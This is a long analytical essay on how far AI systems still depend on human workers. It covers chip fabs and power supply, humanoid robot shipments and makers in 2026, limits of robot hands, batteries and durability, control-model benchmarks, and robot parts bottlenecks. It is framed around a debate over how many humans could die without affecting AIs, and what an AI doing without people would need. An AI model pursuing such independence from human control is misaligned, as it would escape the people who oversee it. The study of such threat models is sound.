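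Collier's harder objection to the first reply was that a fab depends on many suppliers, and a firm that makes an obscure valve has less reason than TSMC to train an AI on its workers' habits. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover most of these jobs, much as one language model learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. She adds in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies could take over suppliers that were slow to automate. They could do this with a few important suppliers, but probably not with thousands.

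How well the second reply works depends on timing. Trial and error in a fab is slow, because a bad setting early in the process may not show up until tests on the finished wafer weeks later. An AI that began learning only after everyone had died would have to learn enough before its grid and chips failed. It would have much less left to learn if it had already practised for years beside human technicians. Lee's thought experiment removes the experts overnight, whereas companies are trying to transfer the knowledge while the experts are still at work. TSMC has transferred it to plants in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan, though it relied on experienced staff to teach the new ones.

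### How many people does AI need today?

Neither Cotra nor Lee gave a calculation to support her guess of tens of millions of people. Lee had used the same number for a society run on AI-directed human labour, but said he did not know whether the answer was millions or hundreds of millions. The figures for TSMC and data centers add up to about 2.4 million people, many of whom do work unrelated to AI. If Cotra is right, most of the people AI needs are elsewhere, in power, mining, chemicals, machinery, transport and construction.

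A proper count would have to include workers throughout the supply chain. TSMC alone lists five major suppliers for each of five groups of materials: raw wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases, and the slurries, pads and disks used to polish wafers. Each supplier has suppliers of its own. Input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, can help trace these purchases and estimate the labour behind them. But the tables group very different firms together, so they would not show if a whole industry depended on forty people in one workshop.

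The count would also need a rule for shared work. Suppose that 100,000 people maintain a country's grid and AI uses 5% of its electricity. A proportional count would assign 5,000 of them to AI, but 5,000 people could not maintain the whole grid. The AI might need most of the 100,000 unless it could abandon all the lines except those serving its data centers. Cotra asks how many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs, which calls for the minimum number of workers rather than the proportional share. The minimum is harder to calculate because it depends on what the AI would give up.

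Some jobs also become urgent sooner than others. Without gas pipeline crews, some power plants might stop within days. Without fab technicians, chip output would collapse, but the chips already in data centers could run for years. Construction workers would be needed only to expand the AI's facilities or replace old buildings. A count of essential workers would therefore be more useful if it showed how soon each group is needed. It should also separate rare experts from people whom an AI could replace by giving spoken instructions to someone willing but untrained.

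Finally, the workers need food, housing and medical care, and so do the people who provide these. Counting everyone in that chain could make the total several times larger. It would also make the total fall faster under automation, because a robot that replaces a technician also reduces the need for farmers, builders and nurses.

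## How many humanoid robots are being built, and who is paying?

Much of the work that still needs people, such as replacing a pump beneath a cleanroom or splicing a wire on a hillside, happens where a fixed robot arm is no use. Automating it would require machines that can move around. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

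| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which could not help keep a power plant running. The figure for robot arms is close to IFR's count of industrial robot installations and has grown at a similarly slow rate.

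In 2025, companies made five times as many four-legged robots as humanoids. Customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance, as GlobalFoundries did for its Singapore fab. Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Denain and Rivière trust the growth trend for four-legged robots more than the one for humanoids, because it starts from a larger base and more of the buyers have a practical use for them.

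### Shipments in 2026

In December 2026, Chinese financial media, citing the market research firm Counterpoint Research, reported that makers had shipped more than 38,000 humanoids since January. Counterpoint Research (2026) had counted over 22,000 for the first half of the year, and Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) gives the firm's third-quarter count as over 16,000.

At that pace, makers would ship about 51,000 humanoids in a full year, 3.2 times the 16,000 in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. The doubling time is therefore slightly over seven months (12 × ln 2 / ln 3.2), compared with Epoch's six.

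Extending the trend turns a small difference in doubling time into a large difference in output. If output doubled every six months, it would rise from 16,000 robots in 2025 to about 65 million in 2031. If it doubled every 7.2 months, about five weeks longer, it would reach about 16 million, a quarter as many.

The underlying counts vary by much more than that. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a count of more than 40,000 for China from another industry group. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, 432% more than a year earlier, which by itself would imply a doubling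 time of five months. Differing definitions probably explain some of the disagreement. Several companies sell a humanlike upper body on wheels, and not everyone counts robots that a maker keeps for its own use.

So few robots are being built that one company can also noticeably change the world total. UBTECH, a Chinese maker, went from 4.4% of the market in the first half of 2026 to 19.8% in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Its shipments must have risen from about 500 a quarter to about 3,200, roughly half of the worldwide increase. The largest maker, AgiBot, shipped about as many robots per quarter as before.

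An established industry can add more machines than a new one while growing far more slowly. Industrial robot installations rose 11% in 2025, an increase of about 60,000, which is probably more than all the humanoids that will ship in 2026.

Market researchers expect growth in humanoid shipments to slow from its recent pace of doubling every seven months. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments a year by 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000. Going from 50,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 would mean doubling about every 14 months. These forecasts may be too low. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 sales in China from 28,000 at the start of the year to 50,000 by the middle.

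### The makers

Nearly all of these robots are Chinese. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). IDC's data put their share at 95% (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Estimates for 2025 were 85% to 90%.

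China is also the main customer. Buyers there took 77.9% of the robots, according to IDC data reported by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Chinese makers therefore exported at least a sixth of world shipments.

By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three quarters of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, with about 9,700 from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree. Unitree's third-quarter share suggests it shipped about 4,200 more, bringing its nine-month total to about 11,000, compared with just over 5,000 in all of 2025. Its main model, the small G1, sells mostly to researchers and teachers.

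UBTECH is smaller but aims more directly at factories, and most of its customers make cars or electronics. In 2026 it raised its shipment guidance for the Walker S, its industrial humanoid, from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It is also aiming for the capacity to build 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, but that is twice its Walker S guidance and should not be counted as output. Infox.ru attributes UBTECH's recent sales growth to a different line of robots, designed to interact with visitors.

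*China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes China's lead mainly to its suppliers. More than half of the hundred key suppliers of parts such as reducers, motors and 3D cameras are Chinese, so local makers can build faster and more cheaply than rivals who import. American makers are far behind. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). If demand suddenly jumped, most of the early growth in production would therefore have to come from China.

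### Tesla's production line

Press reports about Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, conflict. According to one headline, the company is making 20,000 robots a week, while another report describes an early production ramp-up, with volume production in late 2027. Tesla's statements fit the second account much better.

In spring 2026, Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reported progress on its Optimus humanoid robot "ahead of mass production". On that quarter's investor call, Tesla said it was preparing its plant in Fremont, California, for "starter production" later in the year, with significant numbers to follow in 2027. Its second-quarter filing listed both Optimus lines, in California and Texas, as under construction and gave no capacity for either.

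Elon Musk has also warned investors that Optimus will be the hardest product to scale that Tesla has ever made, because everything in it is new. A car maker can buy wheels and windshields from existing suppliers, but for Optimus Tesla had to create a supply chain or make the parts itself. On its second-quarter call, Tesla nonetheless gave long-term targets of 1 million robots a year for the third version of Optimus and 10 million for the fourth.

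According to CFi.CN's *特斯拉Optimus量产提速* (2026), Tesla later told its shareholder meeting that the Fremont line had begun an early production ramp and that the company aimed to reach production at scale in the fourth quarter of 2027. A rate of 20,000 a week is about 1 million a year, so the headline with that figure may have reported a goal as actual output.

### Investors and customers

Figure AI announced a $675 million private funding round in 2024 and another of more than $1 billion in 2025, which valued the company at $39 billion. In 2025 the Chinese government also announced a venture fund meant to draw in nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over 20 years. Humanoids will get only part of this, because the fund also covers AI and other advanced technologies.

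Companies in China that work on embodied AI, meaning AI for machines that act in the physical world, raised about 93.5 billion yuan ($14 billion) in the first half of 2026, roughly five times as much as a year earlier. The figures come from a study by a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which Jinrongjie's *中国信息通信研究院人工智能研究所等发布报告* (2026) summarised. Twenty of the companies had valuations of at least 10 billion yuan. UBTECH was already listed, and Unitree joined the Shanghai exchange's technology board in 2026.

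Customers are spending much less. Morgan Stanley estimates that China's humanoid market will be worth $2 billion in 2026, excluding prototypes, trials before an order and robots for a maker's own use, according to a news item published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Investors put in about seven times as much in six months as customers are expected to spend in the whole year. The comparison is loose, because the investment also pays for software, parts and other kinds of robot. New industries usually spend heavily before they sell much, and for now investors are paying for most of this one's growth.

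Morgan Stanley's estimates work out to about $40,000 per robot in 2026 and $34,000 in 2030. AgiBot's reported revenue implies a similar price. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company reports revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, or at most 206,000 yuan ($31,000) for each humanoid it shipped. Its 2025 revenue of 1.05 billion yuan, divided by about 5,100 robots, also gives 206,000 yuan. Revenue per robot did not visibly fall as AgiBot's output grew rapidly, although a shift towards more expensive models could be hiding price cuts.

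Averages also hide large differences between machines. *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), from the consultancy Roland Berger, puts an advanced humanoid at about three times the price of an entry-level one. A school that buys a small walking robot and a car maker that buys a machine to carry boxes each add one to the shipment count.

### What buyers do with the robots

Counterpoint divides the first half of 2026 by use. The last column applies its percentages to 22,000 robots.

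| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shows, research and collecting data | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Guiding and serving visitors | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

About 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months. Factories install around 300,000 conventional industrial robots in the same time.

In the largest group, many robots dance or perform, and China has a busy rental market for this. Others help develop better robots. Operators guide them through tasks such as folding or sorting, and developers train AI models on the recordings. Leju Robotics, the fifth-largest maker in that period, has put its robots into several such training centres. These machines produce nothing a factory could sell, and some of their buyers belong to the robot industry itself. But later robots may need the recordings to do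 useful work, so the purchases could have value beyond publicity.

Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, found that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The two firms may be categorizing much the same robots differently. A humanoid that greets shoppers or performs at a paid event has a commercial use, but it does not make or move goods. Counterpoint's narrower categories are therefore more useful for judging whether robots could replace the people in the AI production stack.

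Most of the robots added in the third quarter's growth went to parks, shops and other public places. The Chinese theme park company Chimelong alone may have nearly 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of 2026. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, said use in industry and logistics was also growing but still consisted mostly of pilot projects.

Some humanoid robots are doing real work. AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson Electronics, which makes car parts. Galbot, another Chinese maker, has tested its robots at the battery manufacturer CATL. Galbot's robots also work in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan, where they have moved from a trial to regular operation. None of these announcements compares a robot's hourly output with a person's or gives the number of people standing by to help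 it.

Counterpoint expects paid physical work to become the main use of humanoids soon. It has forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics took 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple in about a year. Counterpoint expects the industrial expansion to become noticeable only in the first half of 2027, which leaves little time for that increase.

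### Has production outrun demand?

*China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) argues that Chinese companies have shown they can build humanoids in quantity, but have yet to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building so many. Denain and Rivière write that most of today's humanoids "can't do much genuinely useful work". They call the six-month doubling time anomalous because they consider current demand a poor guide to what would happen if the robots became useful.

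CAICT shares some of these doubts, although its government promotes the industry. It concludes that humanoid companies have not yet found a self-sustaining business model, and it expects the first big round of failures within two to three years. Its study lists 251 companies in Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai, about 62% of the total, which implies a total of around 400. Not all of them build complete robots, but five makers account for about 85% of world shipments, leaving about 15% for all the others.

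The makers reply that they have moved beyond prototypes and that customers are paying. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. It told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that this output shows its ability to make robots steadily at scale and, "crucially, to deploy them effectively". Unitree's profit nearly quadrupled from a year earlier to 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan.

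Unitree's profit is good evidence that it can sell robots for more than they cost to make. It doesn't show whether the robots can replace workers, because Unitree also sells many four-legged robots, and researchers and teachers buy many of its humanoids. A robot that often falls over can still be useful in a laboratory, but a factory would not accept it. Repeat orders from factories that had already used the robots for a year would be much stronger evidence that they can replace workers, especially if the factories also reported how often people had to step in.

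A collapse in demand for dancing robots would slow the industry, but not return it to its 2024 level. The assembly lines and parts suppliers would still exist, and somebody could buy them cheaply and hire the engineers who know how to run them. If humanoids became capable of maintenance work a few years later, production could restart at tens of thousands a year rather than a few hundred. Today's investment therefore brings the end of AI's dependence on human hands closer, even if many investors lose their money.

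Toyota may provide the biggest test of industrial demand. It plans to put 400,000 robots into factories, 150,000 in its own plants and 250,000 at its suppliers, and to spend up to $6.4 billion a year on automation from 2028. Infox.ru describes all 400,000 as humanoids, but The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026) reports that the plan includes other robots and replacements for existing equipment. If one in ten were humanoid, Toyota and its suppliers would need 40,000, slightly more than manufacturers shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

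## What can robot bodies not yet do?

To take over maintaining a fab or a power line, a humanoid would need hands that can fit small parts, joints that can carry loads all day, enough energy for a full shift, and components that last for years. Current robots are much closer to meeting some of these requirements than others.

### Hands and touch

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, according to roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Some receptors respond to pressure and others to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can grip a part just firmly enough. A robot that works only from camera images has to guess how hard its fingers are pressing, and the fingers often hide the part from the camera.

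Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match and takes four times as long to light one. Losing touch in her fingertips slowed her down but did not prevent her from doing this task, though she could still feel with the rest of her hand.

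Most working robots grip with two parallel jaws or with suction cups. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. The founders of Kyber Labs told Koetsier that no robot hands were doing routine work and that the best ones "break all the time", but the company is developing a rival hand and has an interest in saying so. The trade press article *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that developers have yet to prove that multi-fingered hands can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost, although competition among Chinese suppliers is pushing prices down.

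*Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) tested a robot hand that had learned from human demonstrations. The hand succeeded 81.7% of the time at picking up and placing objects, and 63.9% of the time at harder manipulation and tool use. A person would rarely fail at such tasks. Most failures came from poor aim or too little contact force, and few from misunderstanding the task. Either better touch sensors or better control of the same hand might fix the force problem.

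### Actuators

An actuator is the motor, gearing and control unit that moves a robot's joint. Electric motors spin fast but weakly, so most joints need a precision reducer, a compact gearbox that turns this spin into slow, strong movement. Doubling a motor's turning force takes twice the current, which produces four times the heat in its windings. The motor heats up even when the robot is only holding a box still. A larger motor would run cooler, but the other joints would have to carry its extra weight.

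Boston Dynamics rates the 2026 version of Atlas, which weighs about 90 kg, for lifting 50 kg briefly or 30 kg repeatedly. Ignoring the weight of the arms, heat in the motors rises with the square of the load, so lifting 50 kg would produce about 2.8 times as much heat as lifting 30 kg. American workplace guidance recommends that a person lift no more than 23 kg in ideal conditions. The strongest humanoids can therefore already lift as much as an employer should ask of a worker, but cheap ones cannot. Unitree rates each arm of its basic G1 for about 2 kg.

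Wear is a bigger problem than strength. Makers commonly rate one type of robot gearbox for 7,000 hours at full load, by which time they expect one in ten to have failed. If a robot had 28 of these gearboxes, all fully loaded, the chance that every one still worked after 7,000 hours would be about 5% (0.9²⁸). A robot working 20 hours a day would reach 7,000 hours in about a year. This estimate is pessimistic, because real joints seldom work at full load and lighter loads greatly extend a gearbox's life.

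Walking humanoids can also be dangerous to people nearby. Most have stiff legs and keep their balance with powerful motors, whereas human legs store energy in stretchy tendons. When such a robot falls, its legs can swing hard enough to injure somebody. Doubling all of a robot's dimensions makes it eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that the energy in a fall grows at least as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. This danger will slow the use of humanoids alongside people, but it would matter much less in a plant where nobody works.

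### Batteries

A robot's working time on one charge is its battery energy divided by its average power draw. Figure 03, a humanoid that Figure AI launched in late 2025, has a 2.3 kWh battery. Tesla has said an early version of Optimus drew about 500 watts when walking briskly. At that rate, Figure 03 would run for 2,300 ÷ 500 = 4.6 hours. Figure AI claims about five hours, which implies an average draw of about 460 watts.

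The robot charges at up to 2 kW, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes. At that rate, it could work about 19 hours a day in five-hour stretches, using roughly 9 kWh. A manual worker eats about 3.5 kWh of food a day and can work an eight-hour shift on a packed lunch. The robot's electricity costs a dollar or two a day, but storing it is difficult. A kilogram of body fat holds about 9 kWh, compared with about 0.25 kWh for a kilogram of lithium battery. Muscles waste most of the energy they use, but a kilogram of fat still powers far more work than a kilogram of battery.

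Other machines have similar limits. *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026) puts the running time of humanoids at two to four hours, while industrial shifts last eight to twelve. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an Epoch AI study, puts it at two hours for the best four-legged robots and 10 to 20 hours for wheeled robots.

Short running time adds cost inside a factory but does not prevent the work. UBTECH's Walker S2 can swap its own battery there in about three minutes, but a robot repairing a power line on a hillside would need a truck full of spare batteries. Frequent charging also wears batteries out. At four full charges a day, a battery reaches 1,000 cycles in about eight months, and by then many lithium batteries have lost a noticeable part of their capacity.

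### Reliability and repair

Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift and needs a person's help for five minutes whenever an action fails. It would need help about ten times per shift if 99% of its actions succeeded, and about once every ten shifts if 99.99% did. The table also shows how many helpers a million such robots would need on each shift if the helpers never had to travel.

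| Success per action | Calls for help per shift | Chance of a shift without help | Helpers per million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 104,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 10,400 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 1,040 |

At 99.99%, about a thousand people could keep a million robots running, which is close to the scenario Cotra proposed and Lee rejected. Lee's objection would still apply if the failures happened in mines and crawl spaces, because the helpers would spend most of their time travelling. Helpers who could fix problems remotely would not have to travel, and an AI might eventually replace them.

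The best commercial systems are near the top of this table. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots pick up items with over 99% reliability, and possibly 99.9%. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes robot-control models, has published a customer's account of steady improvement with each new model, though the customer still has a remote team ready to step in.

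A robot that can notice a mistake and try again may need far less human help than its error rate suggests. A robot running DYNA-1, a model from DYNA Robotics, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. That implies about five bad folds, but nobody had to intervene.

Mechanical breakdowns are harder to assess, because humanoid makers publish little about how long their robots run between repairs. One of the longer records comes from Figure AI, whose earlier model, Figure 02, worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for about 11 months. It ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, and its forearm failed more often than any other part of its hardware. A full-time employee works more hours than that in a year, and can keep doing so for decades because the body repairs small injuries by itself.

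Durability is the weakness that most concerns Lee. In his debate with Cotra, he contrasted the human body with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days. Durability also affects how quickly a robot pays for itself. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) describes a $30,000 robot that replaces workers costing $30 an hour. It pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of round-the-clock work. At a third of human speed it would need 3,000 hours, more than twice the total that Figure AI reported from BMW, and any repairs would lengthen the payback time.

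Conventional factory robots last for many years with maintenance, but humanoids have more joints in less space, and they fall over. Even so, frequent breakdowns would not keep AI dependent on people if robots could replace one another's forearms. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could cope with weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing the bodies, but he doubts that this could be done across a whole economy.

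### What robot-control models can do

Developers mostly control robot hands with specialised models trained on recordings of robots and people doing tasks. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a newer approach, a general AI model processes camera images, writes code to move the arm, checks the result and tries again.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at Apple, using a real arm with a two-finger gripper. Each model had nine attempts at each of twelve tabletop tasks, such as nesting cups, sorting tools and pushing cubes into a row with a spatula. *X-World* (2026) tested specialised models on six tasks, including stacking blocks and putting a bowl in a drawer, with 20 attempts at each.

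| Controller | Test | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins for 24 hours | over 850 | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Apple's twelve tasks | 108 | 96.3% |
| FLUX 3 Action | Apple's twelve tasks | 108 | 45.4% |
| π0.5 | Apple's twelve tasks | 108 | 27.8% |
| X-World | X-World's six tasks | 120 | 81.7% |
| π0.5 | X-World's six tasks | 120 | 45.0% |

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored very differently in two tests, so success rates from different tests are not comparable. Apple's comparison also favoured Claude by letting it reset the arm after a collision stopped it, whereas such a collision ended a rival's trial. Without resets, Claude succeeded in 94 trials instead of 104 and was still far ahead.

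But Claude was slow. Its successful trials took 280 seconds on average, and it spent 211 of those seconds reasoning while the arm mostly waited. Even if reasoning took no time, the movements would take 69 seconds. Rivière and Denain found that robots usually work three to ten times more slowly than people. At those speeds, a robot working 20 hours a day does about two to seven hours of human work.

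Specialised models do best on tasks they have trained on. *π0.7* (2026), which describes a newer Physical Intelligence model, reports success rates that often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and range from 60% to 80% on unfamiliar ones. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several robot-control models on tasks that require everyday physical reasoning, and none exceeded a 30% success rate on any task. The models never succeeded when the object they needed was inside a container. They also lost track of objects that had gone out of sight because they could not use earlier observations, a problem that better hands would not fix.

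Practice can help a great deal. Bagherieh and colleagues let Claude practise 42 simulated two-arm tasks up to 48 times each and save notes and code. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. Smaller models also did much better with Claude's notes than with their own. One robot's experience could therefore improve many others, whereas human technicians have to teach each apprentice separately.

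### Brain or body?

Cotra thinks control limits robots more than their bodies do, as she believes it did for self-driving cars. Apple's experiments strongly support this view. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35.2% of the time, while the later Opus 5.5 succeeded 82.8% of the time with the same control software and gripper.

The robot's body mattered more in the failures that remained. Of Opus 5.5's 206 failures, 101 involved objects too heavy or awkwardly shaped for an ordinary two-finger grip. The system could still handle some of these objects in other ways. When a pomegranate was too wide for the gripper, the system sometimes pinned it against a heavier object, slid the gripper underneath and lifted it as a forklift would.

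Robot control may also have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models in its dataset typically used about 1% as much training computation as leading AI models in other fields. But more computation may not help much without suitable data. According to The Robot Report, simulation works well for training running and acrobatics but poorly for dexterity, so companies still depend on recordings of human-operated robots.

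Tesla and Figure AI have said they will train their humanoids mainly on video of people working. Brooks thinks this is the wrong data, because video leaves out the forces involved. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already found ways to capture and prepare the information that matters. Nobody has an equally good way to record touch, store it and play it back. In the autumn of 2025, Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

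Apple's results weaken part of this argument. Claude had no robot demonstrations to learn from, with or without touch, and still handled cups, bowls and tools. But none of the twelve tasks required it to feel for something out of sight or tighten a seal. When a reader pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job, Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is well below what factory work requires. People with normal touch can find the right object in a bag without looking, and he says factory workers do similar things all the time.

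Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that hardware is not the bottleneck. People began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators in the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a skilled person can do a job through a machine, the machine's body must be good enough for that job. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, a pair of rigid fingers worked by a cable. According to a Red Hat podcast about robotics, D. W. Dorrance, a sawmill operator who lost his right hand, invented a split hook in 1912 and went back to work with it.

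The amputees are good evidence that a clever user can compensate for a crude hand. But many have one natural hand to do the delicate part of a job, and all have a lifetime's knowledge of how objects behave. Cleveland Clinic notes that users of traditional prostheses must constantly watch the limb and have trouble learning to correct a grip that is too tight or too loose. A robot with several cameras could watch its hand more easily, except when working inside a machine. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even perfect control would leave some human tasks beyond current hardware.

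Remote manipulators also do little to answer Lee, who asks whether millions of machines could keep doing a job affordably. Binder mainly asks whether a machine can do the job at all. A surgical robot can be worth its price despite expensive servicing because the operation is valuable, but a robot that replaces a warehouse worker has to be cheap for every hour it runs.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

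Physical Intelligence compared people and AI folding shirts with the same two-arm robot, for which its π0.7 model had no folding data. The model succeeded 80% of the time, while ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience on various robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts with this one. With their own hands, they would presumably have folded nearly every shirt. The model had therefore caught up with people controlling the same robot on this task, and most of the remaining gap with human hands was probably due to the hardware, the remote controls or a lack of practice.

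Letting the operators practise for several weeks would separate these explanations. The arms and grippers would be good enough if success rose to 99%, but the hardware or the remote controls would be at fault if it stopped at 85%. A larger test could ask experienced technicians to maintain part of a chip plant for a month using only remote-controlled robots. The tasks they could not do would be a good list of what robot bodies cannot yet do.

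Testing Brooks's claim would take a different experiment, in which the same robot does fiddly, hidden work, such as fitting an O-ring at the back of a pump, with and without fingertip sensors. If touch made a large difference that better AI models could not make up for, Brooks would be right about the missing sense. Cotra would be right if new models kept improving with today's grippers. She also wants to know whether somebody with $100 million could build an excellent robot hand now. If so, mass production should make it cheaper, but if nobody knows how to build one, a good hand could take much longer.

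The best evidence on Lee's concern would be service records from thousands of robots, showing the hours worked, parts replaced and cost of each repair. He has said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The rise in shipments during 2026 only partly meets that test, because most of the robots went to shows, research and public places, where durability matters less.

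### Making the work easier for robots

Brooks disputes the claim that humanoids will take over human jobs as they are now. He expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, many of them with wheels, simple grippers or suction cups, and thinks people will call them humanoids anyway. An AI trying to do without people would not have to keep the jobs as they are, because it could change the equipment.

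People designed most tools for human fingers, but a robot does not need fingers to use a drill because, as Binder suggests, an engineer can mount the drill directly on the robot's arm. Lee similarly said that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs. Something similar has already happened in shipping, where soft packages and suction grippers have developed together because suction cups can grab such packages quickly.

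Redesigning equipment for automation can be expensive when few customers want it. Nautilus reports that an ordinary laboratory centrifuge costs about $2,000 and an automated one $80,000, although the machines are very similar. Manufacturers sell too few automated centrifuges to justify large production runs. Medra, a lab automation company, therefore uses general-purpose robot arms to operate ordinary instruments. The $78,000 difference would buy two of Binder's $30,000 robots. If millions of robots needed such equipment, its price would probably fall a lot.

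New facilities are the easiest to design for robots. A company planning a solar farm could choose connectors that a two-finger gripper can join, and leave enough room for a wheeled robot between the rows. Existing power lines, fabs and pipelines will contain awkward bolts and cramped spaces for decades. An AI without human help would need robots dexterous enough to maintain that equipment until they had rebuilt or replaced it.

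## Which robot parts would run short first?

A factory can assemble robots only as fast as it gets the parts. To find out which parts would run short first, Denain and Rivière started from a humanoid's bill of materials, which lists each part and its quantity. They divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number one robot needs, which gives the most robots that the supply could support. For example, suppliers make about 3 million high-precision planetary reducers a year, and Epoch's humanoid has six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. The roughly 2 million cycloidal reducers made each year, at four per robot, are also enough for 500,000.

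The part with the lowest ceiling limits how many robots can be built. The table gives Epoch's ceilings and how many times output would have to grow to support 5 million or 15 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think reducer supply could reach that range by 2030 if demand rose suddenly and sharply.

| Part | Humanoids a year at today's output | Growth needed for 5 million | Growth needed for 15 million |
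|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 10× | 30× |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 10× | 30× |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 5× | 15× |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 4× | 12× |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 4× | 12× |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 3.3× | 10× |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | 2× | 6× |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 1.3× | 4× |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 1.1× | 3.3× |

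Makers shipped humanoids at a rate of about 51,000 a year in 2026, a tenth of the lowest ceiling. If shipments kept doubling about every seven months, they would reach that ceiling in two years. The real limit is lower, because the ceilings assume humanoid makers get every part the world produces. Industrial arms also need reducers, and 750,000 four-legged robots would use up the world's supply of planetary reducers. But public data on screws, sensors and motors are patchy, and Denain and Rivière think they have probably undercounted these parts.

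Most other parts are plentiful. Each year the world makes 7 billion cameras, 31 billion tiny silicon sensors that detect motion and similar changes, tens of billions of bearings, and batteries that hold 2 billion kWh. A year's batteries would be enough for about 870 million humanoids with 2.3 kWh packs like Figure 03's. Phone and car makers have already paid for this production capacity.

### Gearboxes

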